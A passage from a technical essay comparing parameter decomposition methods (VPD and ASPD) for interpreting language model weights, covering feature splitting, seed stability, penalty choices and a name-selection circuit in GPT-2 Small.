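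To evaluate a finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search on each batch and run it for more steps. They use the same values of r for every text in the batch, so the search has to find faults that affect many texts. This leaves open how strict the test should be, since even a good decomposition may have some harmless interference that the search can exploit.

### The capacity test

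The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLPs, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, 9,972 ended up live, and an average token needed 205 of those.

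To test for splitting, they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, a range from about 19,000 to 156,000. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, meaning those active at least once in a million tokens. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. In per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the same model, nearly all latents were live at sizes of about 4,000 and 32,000, so the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, as is usual for dictionaries.

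The figure of 9,972 comes from one of the four runs in this test, but uses a different definition of "live". It counts every subcomponent whose average importance is above one in a million. An importance can't exceed 1, so each of these subcomponents must have a nonzero importance at least one time in a million. If the capacity test had counted every nonzero importance as activity, it would have found at least 9,972 live subcomponents, so it presumably ignores very small values. Elsewhere, Bushnaq and colleagues mention that subcomponents often have tiny activations that don't mean anything, which makes it hard to choose a cut-off. So we shouldn't read either figure as the number of mechanisms in the network. The comparison between the four runs is more reliable, because it uses the same definition throughout.

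The argument about sums predicts this result, and nothing comparable exists for sparse dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues report seeing the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories. Earlier, SPD had split subcomponents spuriously when the importance penalty was too strong, but they traced most of this to an implementation detail that let masks fall slightly below zero.

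Their practical advice is a little more cautious than the result. They recommend giving VPD more subcomponents than it needs, but only up to about twice as many, because training tends to work best in that range. A researcher therefore doesn't have to find the right number of subcomponents, but still needs a rough estimate.

A constant count of live subcomponents could also hide the opposite fault, because two mechanisms merged into one subcomponent would count as one at every capacity. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that one subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The penalty on frequent use is meant to separate such pairs.

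### The same number, but the same subcomponents?

The capacity test counts subcomponents without comparing them, so two runs could each have 7,000 and share hardly any. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted two subcomponents as a match if the directions they write to had a cosine similarity above 0.5. If one broad subcomponent has split into several narrow ones, it should match more than one subcomponent in the larger run.

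| Small run compared with large run | Parts with more than one match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, about 4,000 and 32,000 latents | 57.0% |
| VPD, half capacity and four times capacity | 2.7% |

The reported results are similar for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7. The transcoder result is good evidence of splitting. The VPD figure is harder to interpret, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit. The share of subcomponents with exactly one match would be more useful, since a high share would show that the larger run had found the same parts again.

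Comparing random seeds gives a reason to worry about this. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five seeds, matched each part to the most similar part in another run, and averaged the similarities.

| Method | Average similarity to the closest match in another run |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents that act together | 0.32 |
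| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |

VPD is far from random. Before training, its write directions have a similarity of only 0.13 between runs, and whole subcomponents have a similarity of 0.01. After training, the similarity of whole subcomponents is still low because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, and 0.48 times 0.52 is only 0.25. Still, the average write direction has no match above the 0.5 cut-off used in the splitting test. This doesn't refute the 2.7%, because the seed runs all had the same capacity and an average gives little information about the spread of the values. But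 the 2.7% could be low largely because of subcomponents that match nothing.

The two-dimensional map shows that the number of pieces can be fixed even when there is more than one way to choose them. We can write the identity as one piece for each coordinate, or as two pieces at 45° to these. Both versions have two pieces, need both on nearly every input and copy x exactly, so the loss doesn't favour either. Two runs could therefore return different pairs, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 between their directions, or 0.5 between whole pieces. Comparing only the number of pieces would miss this difference.

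Grouping subcomponents should remove any disagreement caused by this freedom, because the two pieces add up to the same matrix in either version. But in Bushnaq and colleagues' test, the groups' agreement was 0.32, hardly better than that of single subcomponents. They say they hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so a better procedure might recover more agreement. The evidence so far points to real differences between runs.

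Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions, all faithful to how it computes, and they think that faithfulness matters more than agreement between seeds. That may be right, but it means giving up the claim that there is one correct set of units. Neither method fully passes the stability test. Ordinary transcoders do well when the seed changes but badly when the dictionary grows. VPD finds about the same number of parts when its capacity changes, but many of the individual parts don't reappear when the seed changes.

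### How well do the needed subcomponents reproduce the network?

If the importances are right, we can remove every part of the model that an input doesn't need without making the model's predictions worse. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by measuring the model's prediction loss with different parts removed. They also converted each loss into the share of the original training compute needed to reach it. Late in training, it takes a lot of compute to reduce the loss slightly, so a slightly higher loss can correspond to a much smaller share.

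| What stays in the model (without Δ) | Prediction loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones fully, others at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each one at the strength of its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

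The second row shows that Δ does very little. In the fourth row, deleting the subcomponents with zero importance raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so they do have some effect. Keeping them at random strength does less damage than deleting them, so together they still contribute something useful. Each one's contribution could be tiny, since there are thousands of them.

Few papers report this figure, so it is hard to judge whether 8% to 27% is a good result. The only comparison Bushnaq and colleagues know of is an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4, which recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer. VPD replaces all 24 matrices at once, which is harder, but in a far smaller model. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

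The damage grows quickly when the masks are chosen to do harm.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search has found ways to remove supposedly unneeded parts that leave the model much worse than one that assigns equal probabilities. After 20 steps, the model's text still makes some sense.

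These figures matter for splitting because the argument that parameter decomposition avoids it assumes that the any-combination rule holds. The trained decomposition satisfies the rule only approximately. It holds up against random masks and a short search, but a longer search breaks it badly. Crude splits like the eight pieces would probably show up even under random masks, but a subtler split that only rare combinations would expose could survive training. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, but they expect that a better search could make the decomposition much more robust.

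VPD is also trained on the model's final output, with no loss on the activations in between. Adding a loss on those activations reduced the error on them from 0.41 to 0.33. This difference is fairly small, so VPD seems to preserve the model's intermediate steps reasonably well without the added loss.

### Transcoders trained on the same objective

Bushnaq and colleagues first compared VPD with transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each MLP's output. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose. The loss rose less with VPD for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or the total number of parameters in use.

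This comparison isn't fair to the transcoders, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. VPD trains on the final output, which is close to what the test measures, while the transcoders have to reproduce every detail of each layer's output, including details that later layers ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained a second set of transcoders on the final output. They had to choose whether each transcoder would read the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders below it (passed-on errors). A transcoder that had captured what its MLP computes should do about equally well either way.

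| Increase in prediction loss | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with passed-on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with passed-on errors | 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's overall advantage disappears here. On clean inputs, VPD raises the loss by about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for transcoders with 16 active latents per layer. But the transcoders fail when test conditions differ from their training. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors, so they work together even though none of them imitates its own MLP. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

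A third set of transcoders, each trained with the rest of the model left intact, was less brittle. Each raised the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19 on its own, but all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. VPD's increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 in this setting too. Part of this steadiness comes from training with random and adversarial masks, which expose VPD to many kinds of partial damage. Bushnaq and colleagues give this explanation and a more basic one, that VPD always runs some of the original weights.

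### Are the subcomponents readable, and does the network use them?

A method could avoid splitting by returning a few thousand parts that nobody can interpret. To check for this, Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection. They gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and had it pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than those trained on the final output. Without this cut-off, its scores were much lower. They justify the cut-off by noting that removing the subcomponents below it raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

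Many subcomponents are active on an easily recognisable kind of word or text. In the second attention layer, one is active on words like "and", "or" and "but", another on the word "it", and a third on the titles and introductions of texts, especially scientific papers. The query and key subcomponents in this layer are mostly spread over several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. One pair, active on almost every token, appears to make several heads attend to the previous token. Methods that treat each head as a unit would describe this as several behaviours, so VPD's unit is coarser here than the attention head.

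There is also some causal evidence. On a short prompt that opens an angle bracket, the original model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents from its weights reduces this to 0.046 and shifts probability to other closing symbols.

In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They pointed its write direction towards the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this hand edit with a small trained update to the same matrix. An update trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both on nearby tokens and across other text. With only 10 training examples, the update had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they picked this case because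 the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

These results show that the model uses the parts. They are weaker evidence that the parts are the right size, because removing half of a mechanism, or two mechanisms at once, would also change the output. The same reasoning applies to the "blue square" latent.

### Tests on larger models

All the results so far come from VPD's developers. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) evaluated VPD from outside that group in *Weights Read and Write Features*, though they were comparing it with their own method, which ties each weight component to a feature in the activations. They trained both methods on one weight matrix from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B.

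On the Gemma matrix, VPD scored 0.20 on intruder detection, the score expected from guessing, while the new method scored 0.62. VPD's components were also highly redundant. On average, two VPD components were both active on 44% of the tokens where at least one of them was, compared with 3% for the new method.

Cao and colleagues think the final output is too distant a signal for training a matrix deep inside a large model. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output improved VPD, but it still did worse than their method. They also tried adding to their own method the removal losses that penalize splitting in VPD. The effects were mixed or negative, so they left these losses out.

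The poor result on Gemma could partly reflect tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues say that applying VPD to a new model usually means adjusting about six settings, three of which need extensive tuning. A rival team has less reason than VPD's developers to spend time on this. But other researchers can't yet rely on a method that falls to chance level without expert tuning. The comparison also used only one number of components for each model, so it tests how readable the components are but leaves open whether VPD would split features at this scale.

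## Which choices of granularity remain in parameter decomposition?

The capacity test showed that VPD doesn't use more subcomponents just because the researcher allows more. But the researcher also chooses the limit on rank, the weights of two penalties, the cut-off for what counts as active, and the sample of text. Each of these choices could still make the subcomponents broader or narrower.

### Rank and importance

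Every subcomponent has rank one, so a mechanism of higher rank must be split into several subcomponents. For instance, a matrix that rotates a two-dimensional vector by 90 degrees requires two subcomponents, even if a person would find the whole rotation easier to understand.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that this limit also makes the any-combination rule stricter than necessary. In the earlier example, one part raises a score by 5, another lowers it by 5, and both count as needed. If they formed a single rank-two component, a mask would scale both equally, so they would always cancel and the component would count as unneeded. VPD groups pieces only after training, so it always applies the stricter version. It is unclear whether this causes much trouble in practice.

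The importance penalty adds up gᵖ, where g is a causal importance, so the exponent p determines how much a partial importance adds to the penalty. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 at p = 2 but about 0.4 at p = 0.4. VPD lowers p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, because a large p is easier to optimize and a small p comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

In a sparse dictionary, a penalty exponent p above 1 would favor splitting. At p = 2, one latent with value 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two latents with value 0.5 add only 0.5 in total. The SPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues explains why importances behave differently. If a needed subcomponent splits into two halves, the network needs both halves in full, so each has an importance near 1 and the penalty doubles.

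The weight on the importance penalty is one of VPD's most sensitive settings. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, too high a weight makes the decomposition collapse and reproduce the network badly, while too low a weight leaves too many subcomponents active at once. Between these extremes, the weight determines how much a subcomponent must affect the output to be worth keeping.

### When 64 circuits cost the same as eight

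Even a well-chosen importance weight can't always distinguish one unit from several. The clearest case is the toy network of 64 circuits mentioned earlier, from the post *Ping pong computation in superposition*. The network can compute without any error because only one circuit runs at a time.

In a simplified version of the problem, a matrix connects eight origin neurons to eight target neurons, and each of its 64 entries belongs to a different circuit. When the circuit from origin 3 to target 5 runs, only origin 3 has a nonzero value. The matrix sends that value to all eight targets, and we assume that later steps discard the seven unwanted copies.

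We could treat each entry as a unit, which gives 64 rank-one matrices. A matrix with only one nonzero column also has rank one, so we could instead combine the eight entries in each column into one unit, which gives eight units. Combining the entries in each row gives a different set of eight. In all three descriptions, the network needs one unit per input, and we can remove any combination of the others without changing the result. The importance penalty is therefore the same for all three, whatever its weight.

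### The frequency penalty

VPD breaks this tie by penalizing subcomponents that the network needs often. For each subcomponent c, let s_c be the sum of gᵖ over the N tokens in a batch, which is roughly the number of tokens that need it. Then

frequency penalty = (1/N) · sum over c of s_c · log₂(1 + s_c)

Suppose each of the 64 circuits runs on 100 tokens in a batch of 6,400. Without the logarithm, this penalty would be the same as the importance penalty. The logarithm gives one subcomponent that serves 800 tokens a larger penalty than the combined penalty for eight that serve 100 tokens each.

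| | Eight merged units | 64 separate units |
|---|---|---|
| Units needed per token | 1 | 1 |
| Importance penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency penalty | 9.65 | 6.66 |

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial, but they also argue for it from the number of bits needed to store a subcomponent. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers does a little damage each time the network uses it, so keeping the total damage fixed requires smaller rounding errors for subcomponents that are used more often. If the damage per use grows as the n-th power of the error, and each extra bit halves the error, the required number of bits grows as log₂(s)/n.

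This is a reasonable argument, but the ping-pong network doesn't test it, because any penalty that grows faster than linearly with use would also separate the 64 circuits. The exact penalty matters more when two circuits sometimes run together.

Suppose the network needs a rank-one piece on 1,000 tokens. VPD could split it into halves, and 5% of those tokens would need both. Each half would then be needed on 525 tokens. Splitting the piece raises the sum of importances from 1,000 to 1,050, but lowers the sum in the frequency penalty from about 9,967 to 9,491.

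| Weight on the frequency penalty | Cost of one piece | Cost of two halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times the importance weight | 5,984 | 5,795 |
| 0.05 times the importance weight | 1,498 | 1,525 |

VPD should divide the piece at the higher weight and leave it whole at the lower one. Bushnaq and colleagues used the higher weight and recommend it as a starting point. They also warn that too low a weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each involved in too many unrelated things. So the number of subcomponents depends on the weight, even though it hardly depends on capacity.

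The frequency penalty is also large. In the main run on the language model, the frequency and importance penalties together came to 1,102 per token at the last training step, before multiplication by the overall weight. An average token needs 205 subcomponents, so the importance penalty can account for only about a fifth of this total, and the frequency penalty makes up the rest.

Even the batch size has some influence on granularity, because s_c is a total over the batch. Doubling the batch adds about 1 to the logarithm for any common subcomponent. With the weights in the main run, this has the same effect as raising the importance weight by 50%.

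### The cut-off and the text

The importance cut-off has less effect on the units, because it only determines when a trained subcomponent counts as active. Bushnaq and colleagues count any importance above 0 as active for their sparsity figures, but use cut-offs of 0.01 for grouping subcomponents and 0.1 for labelling them. It is usually easy to tell whether a subcomponent is used at all, since a plot of average importances on a logarithmic scale typically has a sharp gap between live and dead subcomponents.

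The choice of text can change the units even when the network's weights stay the same. In the example of the two halves, the 5% overlap depends on the text. If it rose above about 8%, VPD would do better to leave the piece whole, even at the recommended weight.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts to save compute, which would recover only the subcomponents relevant to those texts. These may differ from the subcomponents that the full data would give. If a subcomponent does two jobs and only one comes up in the narrow set, the frequency penalty does not favor separating them. Comparing decompositions of the same model on all the text and on part of it would show how often this happens.

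### Grouping subcomponents into components

A whole mechanism may involve several subcomponents in different matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues group them with the minimum description length principle, which prefers whichever description takes the fewest bits. For k groups, the cost is

cost = sum over groups i of s_i · (log₂ k + α·r_i)

Here s_i is the number of tokens that need at least one member of group i, and r_i is the number of rank-one pieces in that group. The formula covers two ways of explaining what the network does. A reader who has the list of groups needs only the names of the active ones, at log₂ k bits each. A reader who wants to understand a single token without the list needs the weights of every active group, which makes the explanation longer if the groups are large. The setting α determines how much the length of these single-token explanations matters.

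Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that a name takes 10 bits. Subcomponents A, B and C each serve 100 tokens. A and B share 80 of theirs, and C shares 50 of its tokens with both A and B. Treating k as fixed, the costs for these three are

| Grouping | Formula | α = 2 | α = 10 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 3,000 + 300α | 3,600 | 6,000 | **12,000** |
| A with B, C separate | 2,200 + 340α | 2,880 | **5,600** | 12,400 |
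| All three together | 1,700 + 510α | **2,720** | 6,800 | 17,000 |

For the same network, text and subcomponents, the best description has one component at α = 2, two at α = 10 and three at α = 30.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges one pair at a time. It picks at random among the few merges that give the lowest value of the objective, so that it is less likely to get stuck after an early mistake. Once everything is in a single group, it goes back to the step at which merging stopped lowering the objective.

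To choose α, Bushnaq and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for two equally common subcomponents. If a share q of the tokens that need one also need the other, merging them pays when

α < q / (1 − q) · log₂(k) / 2

For A and B, q is 0.8, so the limit is α = 20. A researcher can therefore decide how often two pieces must work together to count as one and calculate α from that. This is easier than guessing α directly, but the researcher still has to choose q. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not sweep α particularly carefully because individual subcomponents were already fairly readable. They rarely used the groups in their analyses.

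The algorithm also groups subcomponents based only on whether they are active on the same token. In an attention layer, a query subcomponent may be active on one token and the matching key subcomponent on an earlier one. The two could form a single mechanism and still never be grouped together.

### How simple, and how robust?

Rank, frequency of use and α all stand in for the simplicity of a subcomponent's computation, for which Bushnaq and colleagues say there is no principled, general measure. VPD looks for a short description of the weights in use, but the goal is a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. They add that there may be other cases like the ping-pong network that they haven't noticed.

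It is also unclear how robust a decomposition should be when someone searches for damaging ways to remove its unneeded parts. If it is not robust enough, explanations of single texts stop combining into explanations of many texts, but requiring too much robustness rules out decompositions that seem good.

A test can be too strict because of superposition, in which circuits that share neurons interfere slightly with one another even when idle. Suppose each idle circuit shifts some score by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards, and we accept a total shift of up to 1. With random masks, the typical total shift stays within this limit for up to about 120,000 idle circuits, but just over 200 are enough to exceed it with the worst possible masks. To pass the test with those masks, a decomposition would need to mark many idle circuits as important, so the strictness of the test affects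 how many units seem to be active on a token.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer. They suggest asking which removals a researcher would realistically make, and on which texts. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology needs the model to behave normally on other subjects, but may not mind if it misbehaves on a few odd inputs. They accept that the idle circuits are slightly involved in the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful.

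This is sensible advice for editing a model, but it makes the standard depend on the researcher's purpose. That is easier to accept if units are tools than if there is one correct set of them. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour also has more reason to worry about unusual inputs than someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology.

### Would variable resolution give a hierarchy?

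At present, VPD mostly treats a subcomponent as either important on a token or not. Bushnaq and colleagues propose training a function that predicts the level of detail at which each subcomponent starts to matter. A researcher could then choose a short description with only the most influential subcomponents, or longer and more accurate ones, up to one that recovers the model's full performance. One decomposition would then offer several scales, as a Matryoshka SAE does.

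A Matryoshka SAE puts the same broad latents first for every text, whereas with variable resolution the order could change from token to token. A narrow subcomponent for emoticons might come first on a token where it has the largest effect. The short description would then leave out minor items but keep the rest in detail, instead of using broader categories.

A parameter decomposition can't contain a complete mechanism for punctuation alongside complete mechanisms for commas and question marks, because its parts have to add up to the network's weights and the overlap between these mechanisms would be counted twice. It could contain one general part for punctuation and smaller corrections for each mark. If the weights divide that way, lowering the resolution would probably remove the corrections first and leave the general part, much like going from a large nested dictionary to a small one.

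Whether that general part belonged to the network would depend on the training. If the low-resolution descriptions were used to train only the function that ranks the subcomponents, the subcomponents themselves would not change. If the subcomponents were also trained to perform well at low resolution, the general part might absorb some of the most common corrections, which would be the equivalent of hedging in a Matryoshka SAE.

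The grouping algorithm already produces another kind of hierarchy, since each merge combines two smaller groups into a larger one. But this hierarchy relates the parts of a mechanism to the whole, so it wouldn't show that a comma is a kind of punctuation.

### Has the choice only moved to the penalties?

A sceptic could say that parameter decomposition has merely moved the choice of granularity from the dictionary size to the penalty weights. The example of the two halves supports this, because the same network and text give different units at different penalty weights. Cao and colleagues also argue that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and that the matrix's weights alone don't show which one the model uses.

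One possible reply is that the any-combination rule excludes many decompositions regardless of the weights. We can check this on the two-dimensional copying map from the capacity argument, where the unsplit decomposition has two pieces and the split one has eight. The input has length 1 and lies midway between the two coordinate axes. The loss is the average squared error under random masks, plus λ for each piece marked as needed.

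| | Error | Penalty | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces, both marked as needed | 0 | 2λ | **0.20** | 1.00 |
| Two pieces, neither marked as needed | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | **0.33** |
| Eight pieces, one marked as needed | 1 | λ | 1.10 | 1.50 |

The accurate decomposition is best when λ is below 1/6. Above that, marking nothing as needed gives a lower loss, despite the poor copy. The eight-piece split is never best, because its error alone exceeds the loss from marking nothing as needed. This fits the warning that too strong an importance penalty makes a decomposition collapse. In this example, λ affects how much of the network VPD describes, but raising or lowering it can't make VPD split the map more finely.

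Granularity also seems to depend heavily on the network itself. Each of the language model's four layers could have up to 9,728 subcomponents and was subject to the same penalties, but the layers ended up with 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 live subcomponents.

However, the reply works only against splits that break the rule. Merging the ping-pong circuits doesn't break the rule, and neither does leaving the two halves as one piece. I think the objection is wrong about splitting but right about merging. The rule limits how finely VPD can divide a network, and the penalties determine how close VPD comes to that limit.

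If this is right, the limit could be a property of the network. Researchers could look for it by decomposing one model on the same text with increasing frequency weights. A higher frequency weight also puts more pressure on VPD to use few subcomponents, so researchers would have to lower the importance weight each time to keep the accuracy steady. If the subcomponents stopped changing over a wide range of weights, that would be good evidence that the network determines their size. If they kept dividing until the decomposition collapsed, the sceptic would have a strong case.

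The researchers would need to check whether each broad subcomponent in one run is close to a sum of narrower ones in the next because, as with the capacity test, counting live subcomponents wouldn't be enough. They would also need several random seeds at every setting, since VPD's subcomponents already differ a good deal between seeds.

A published sweep of this kind is hard to find. Bushnaq and colleagues mention extensive hyperparameter sweeps in which the number of live subcomponents didn't grow with capacity, but that doesn't show whether the subcomponents changed with the weights. The closest result is SPD's splitting under a strong importance penalty, though the implementation fault described earlier caused most of it. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained would be a good place to start, because researchers already know its mechanism and could compare it with the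 subcomponents at each weight.

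## Can activation features and weight components be found together?

Cao and colleagues think that parameter decomposition leaves so much open because it neglects a source of evidence. Suppose we write a weight matrix W as a product UVᵀ, so that each column of U and the matching column of V form a rank-one piece. For any invertible matrix A of the right size,

W = UVᵀ = (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ)

The columns of UA and the rows of A⁻¹Vᵀ form a different set of pieces with the same sum, and W alone gives no reason to prefer either set. Cao and colleagues argue that activations can help decide between the sets by showing what information is present when the network uses a piece and what the piece produces.

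Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) trains a sparse dictionary and a decomposition of a weight matrix together. Each dictionary latent has its own piece of the matrix.

### Pairing latents with weight components

Like a VPD subcomponent, a weight component in ASPD has a read direction v_c and a write direction u_c. A gate g_c, which is 0 or 1, switches it off or on for each token. If x is the matrix's input, the rebuilt output is

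ŷ = sum over c of g_c · (v_c · x) · u_c

Cao and colleagues define reading and writing by what changes when a latent or component is removed. Let aᵢ be the value of latent i. If the dictionary describes activations after the matrix, the write effect of component c on latent i is the drop in aᵢ when we set g_c to 0. If it describes activations before the matrix, the read effect is the drop in g_c when we set aᵢ to 0.

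Ideally, training would penalize the total size of these effects, so that each component read or wrote only a few latents. But the larger experiments have 36,864 components and as many latents, which makes about 1.4 billion pairs to test at every training step. ASPD pairs them in advance instead:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream near the matrix and keeps an average of 32 latents active per token, using BatchTopK.
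2. A decoder rebuilds the residual stream from those latents, as in an SAE.
3. Each active latent switches on its own component, and all other components stay off.
4. The active components rebuild the matrix's output.

If r is the residual stream and r̂ is its reconstruction, the loss is

loss = ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + λ·‖r − r̂‖²

Cao and colleagues scale each error by the variance of what it measures and give the two equal weight.

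The latent only switches its component on or off. The component's strength is v_c · x, and training places no constraint on v_c. ASPD reduces to a transcoder for a single matrix if we require v_c to equal the encoder's direction, have the encoder read x itself, and drop the second error. Cao and colleagues use this version as a baseline.

The pairing guarantees that a latent and its component are active on the same tokens, which is weaker than what the causal definition requires. A component paired with a latent for "John" could read something else that usually accompanies the name, so a separate test is needed to check whether it reads or writes the right thing.

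### Results on three models

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: the first layer's MLP input matrix in GPT-2 Small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen3 8B. Besides intruder detection, they ran two tests with an SAE they had trained separately on the matrix's output.

In the first test, a language model judged whether each component was active on similar text to the SAE latent it affected most. A score of 0 means no better than random pairs, and the maximum is about 2. The second test deleted from the network's weights the components that most influenced a chosen latent. It measured how much of the resulting change fell on that latent, relative to deleting random components, so random deletion would score 1.

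| | ASPD | Transcoder baseline | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection, GPT-2 Small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Intruder detection, Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Intruder detection, Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Similar meaning, GPT-2 Small | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Similar meaning, Gemma 2 2B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Similar meaning, Qwen3 8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Focus of edits, GPT-2 Small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
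| Focus of edits, Gemma 2 2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Focus of edits, Qwen3 8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The transcoder baseline has no loss on the residual stream, yet it does about as well as ASPD in most rows. So most of ASPD's lead over VPD probably doesn't come from rebuilding the activations. ASPD and the baseline share the on-off gates and the loss on the matrix's own output. Adding that loss to VPD helped only a little, which suggests the gates matter more.

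ASPD leads most clearly in intruder detection on Gemma. Cao and colleagues think the baseline does badly there because its encoder takes activations inside the MLP as input, which leaves most components nearly dead. ASPD's encoder takes the residual stream as input, which could explain its advantage, and no experiment separates this from the effect of the extra loss. On GPT-2 the two encoders have almost the same input, so ASPD's lead there (0.68 to 0.54) is better evidence for the rest of its design.

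VPD's scores also depend on what counts as active. When Cao and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, its score rose to 0.53 on GPT-2 but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. With the same cut-off and the added loss on the matrix's output, it reached 0.38 on Gemma, above the transcoder baseline.

The edits are focused only compared with random edits. In the best single-latent result, on Qwen, about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen latent, and the rest was spread over the other latents.

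Cao and colleagues don't compare ASPD with SPD, and they give no compute figures. ASPD should need less compute per token than VPD, which has to run the rest of the model with masked weights and search for damaging masks. Cao and colleagues also don't report how much worse the model predicts text when ASPD's components replace the matrix, which is how Bushnaq and colleagues judged VPD. A small error in the matrix's output could still make the model's predictions much worse if later layers depend on the part that is wrong.

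### A circuit for choosing a name

For a more detailed test, Cao and colleagues decomposed each of the 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 Small's attention layers and MLPs into 6,144 components. They then studied indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 which attention heads do this and roughly what each does. ASPD offers an account of the components inside those heads.

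| Attention head | Role, according to Wang and colleagues | Components found with ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Detects a repeated token | Respond to "John" and write a signal for a duplicate name |
| Layer 4, head 11 | Looks at the previous token | Read the name "John" and write "follows a name" at "went" |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence | Look from the second "John" to tokens that follow a name |
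| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | Receive the signals from layers 3 and 5, and suppress certain names |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the remaining name | Read "female" at "Mary", promote women's names and suppress men's |

Deleting pairs of query and key components from the weights changed the attention patterns as this account predicts. In layer 5, for example, the head stopped attending from the second "John" to "went". This is good evidence that the components contribute to the attention patterns.

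Cao and colleagues used the earlier map to choose which heads and positions to inspect, so the result is weaker evidence that ASPD could find an unknown circuit. The query, key and value matrices in each layer also share one encoder, so components with the same number are active on the same tokens by design. Similar labels for these components therefore aren't independent confirmation.

The account is also incomplete, because Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary". A signal for women's names can explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it would predict "Mary" rather than "Anna". Running the same analysis on a sentence with two women's names would show what the account is missing.

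### Does feature splitting return?

VPD limits splitting by requiring that its components add up to W and that removing any combination of unused components leaves the output unchanged. ASPD drops both requirements, so its dictionary can reintroduce splitting.

Suppose a matrix gives the same output for all punctuation. Let the activation be p + c for a comma and p + q for a question mark, where p, c and q are perpendicular unit vectors and p represents punctuation in general. The matrix is W = upᵀ, so it outputs u in both cases. For simplicity, assume the encoder and the matrix receive the same activations.

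| | General latent kept | One latent per mark |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | p, c and q | p + c and p + q |
| Weight components | upᵀ for p, nothing for c and q | upᵀ for each latent |
| Active latents per token | 2 | 1 |
| Error in either part of the loss | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the components | W | 2W |

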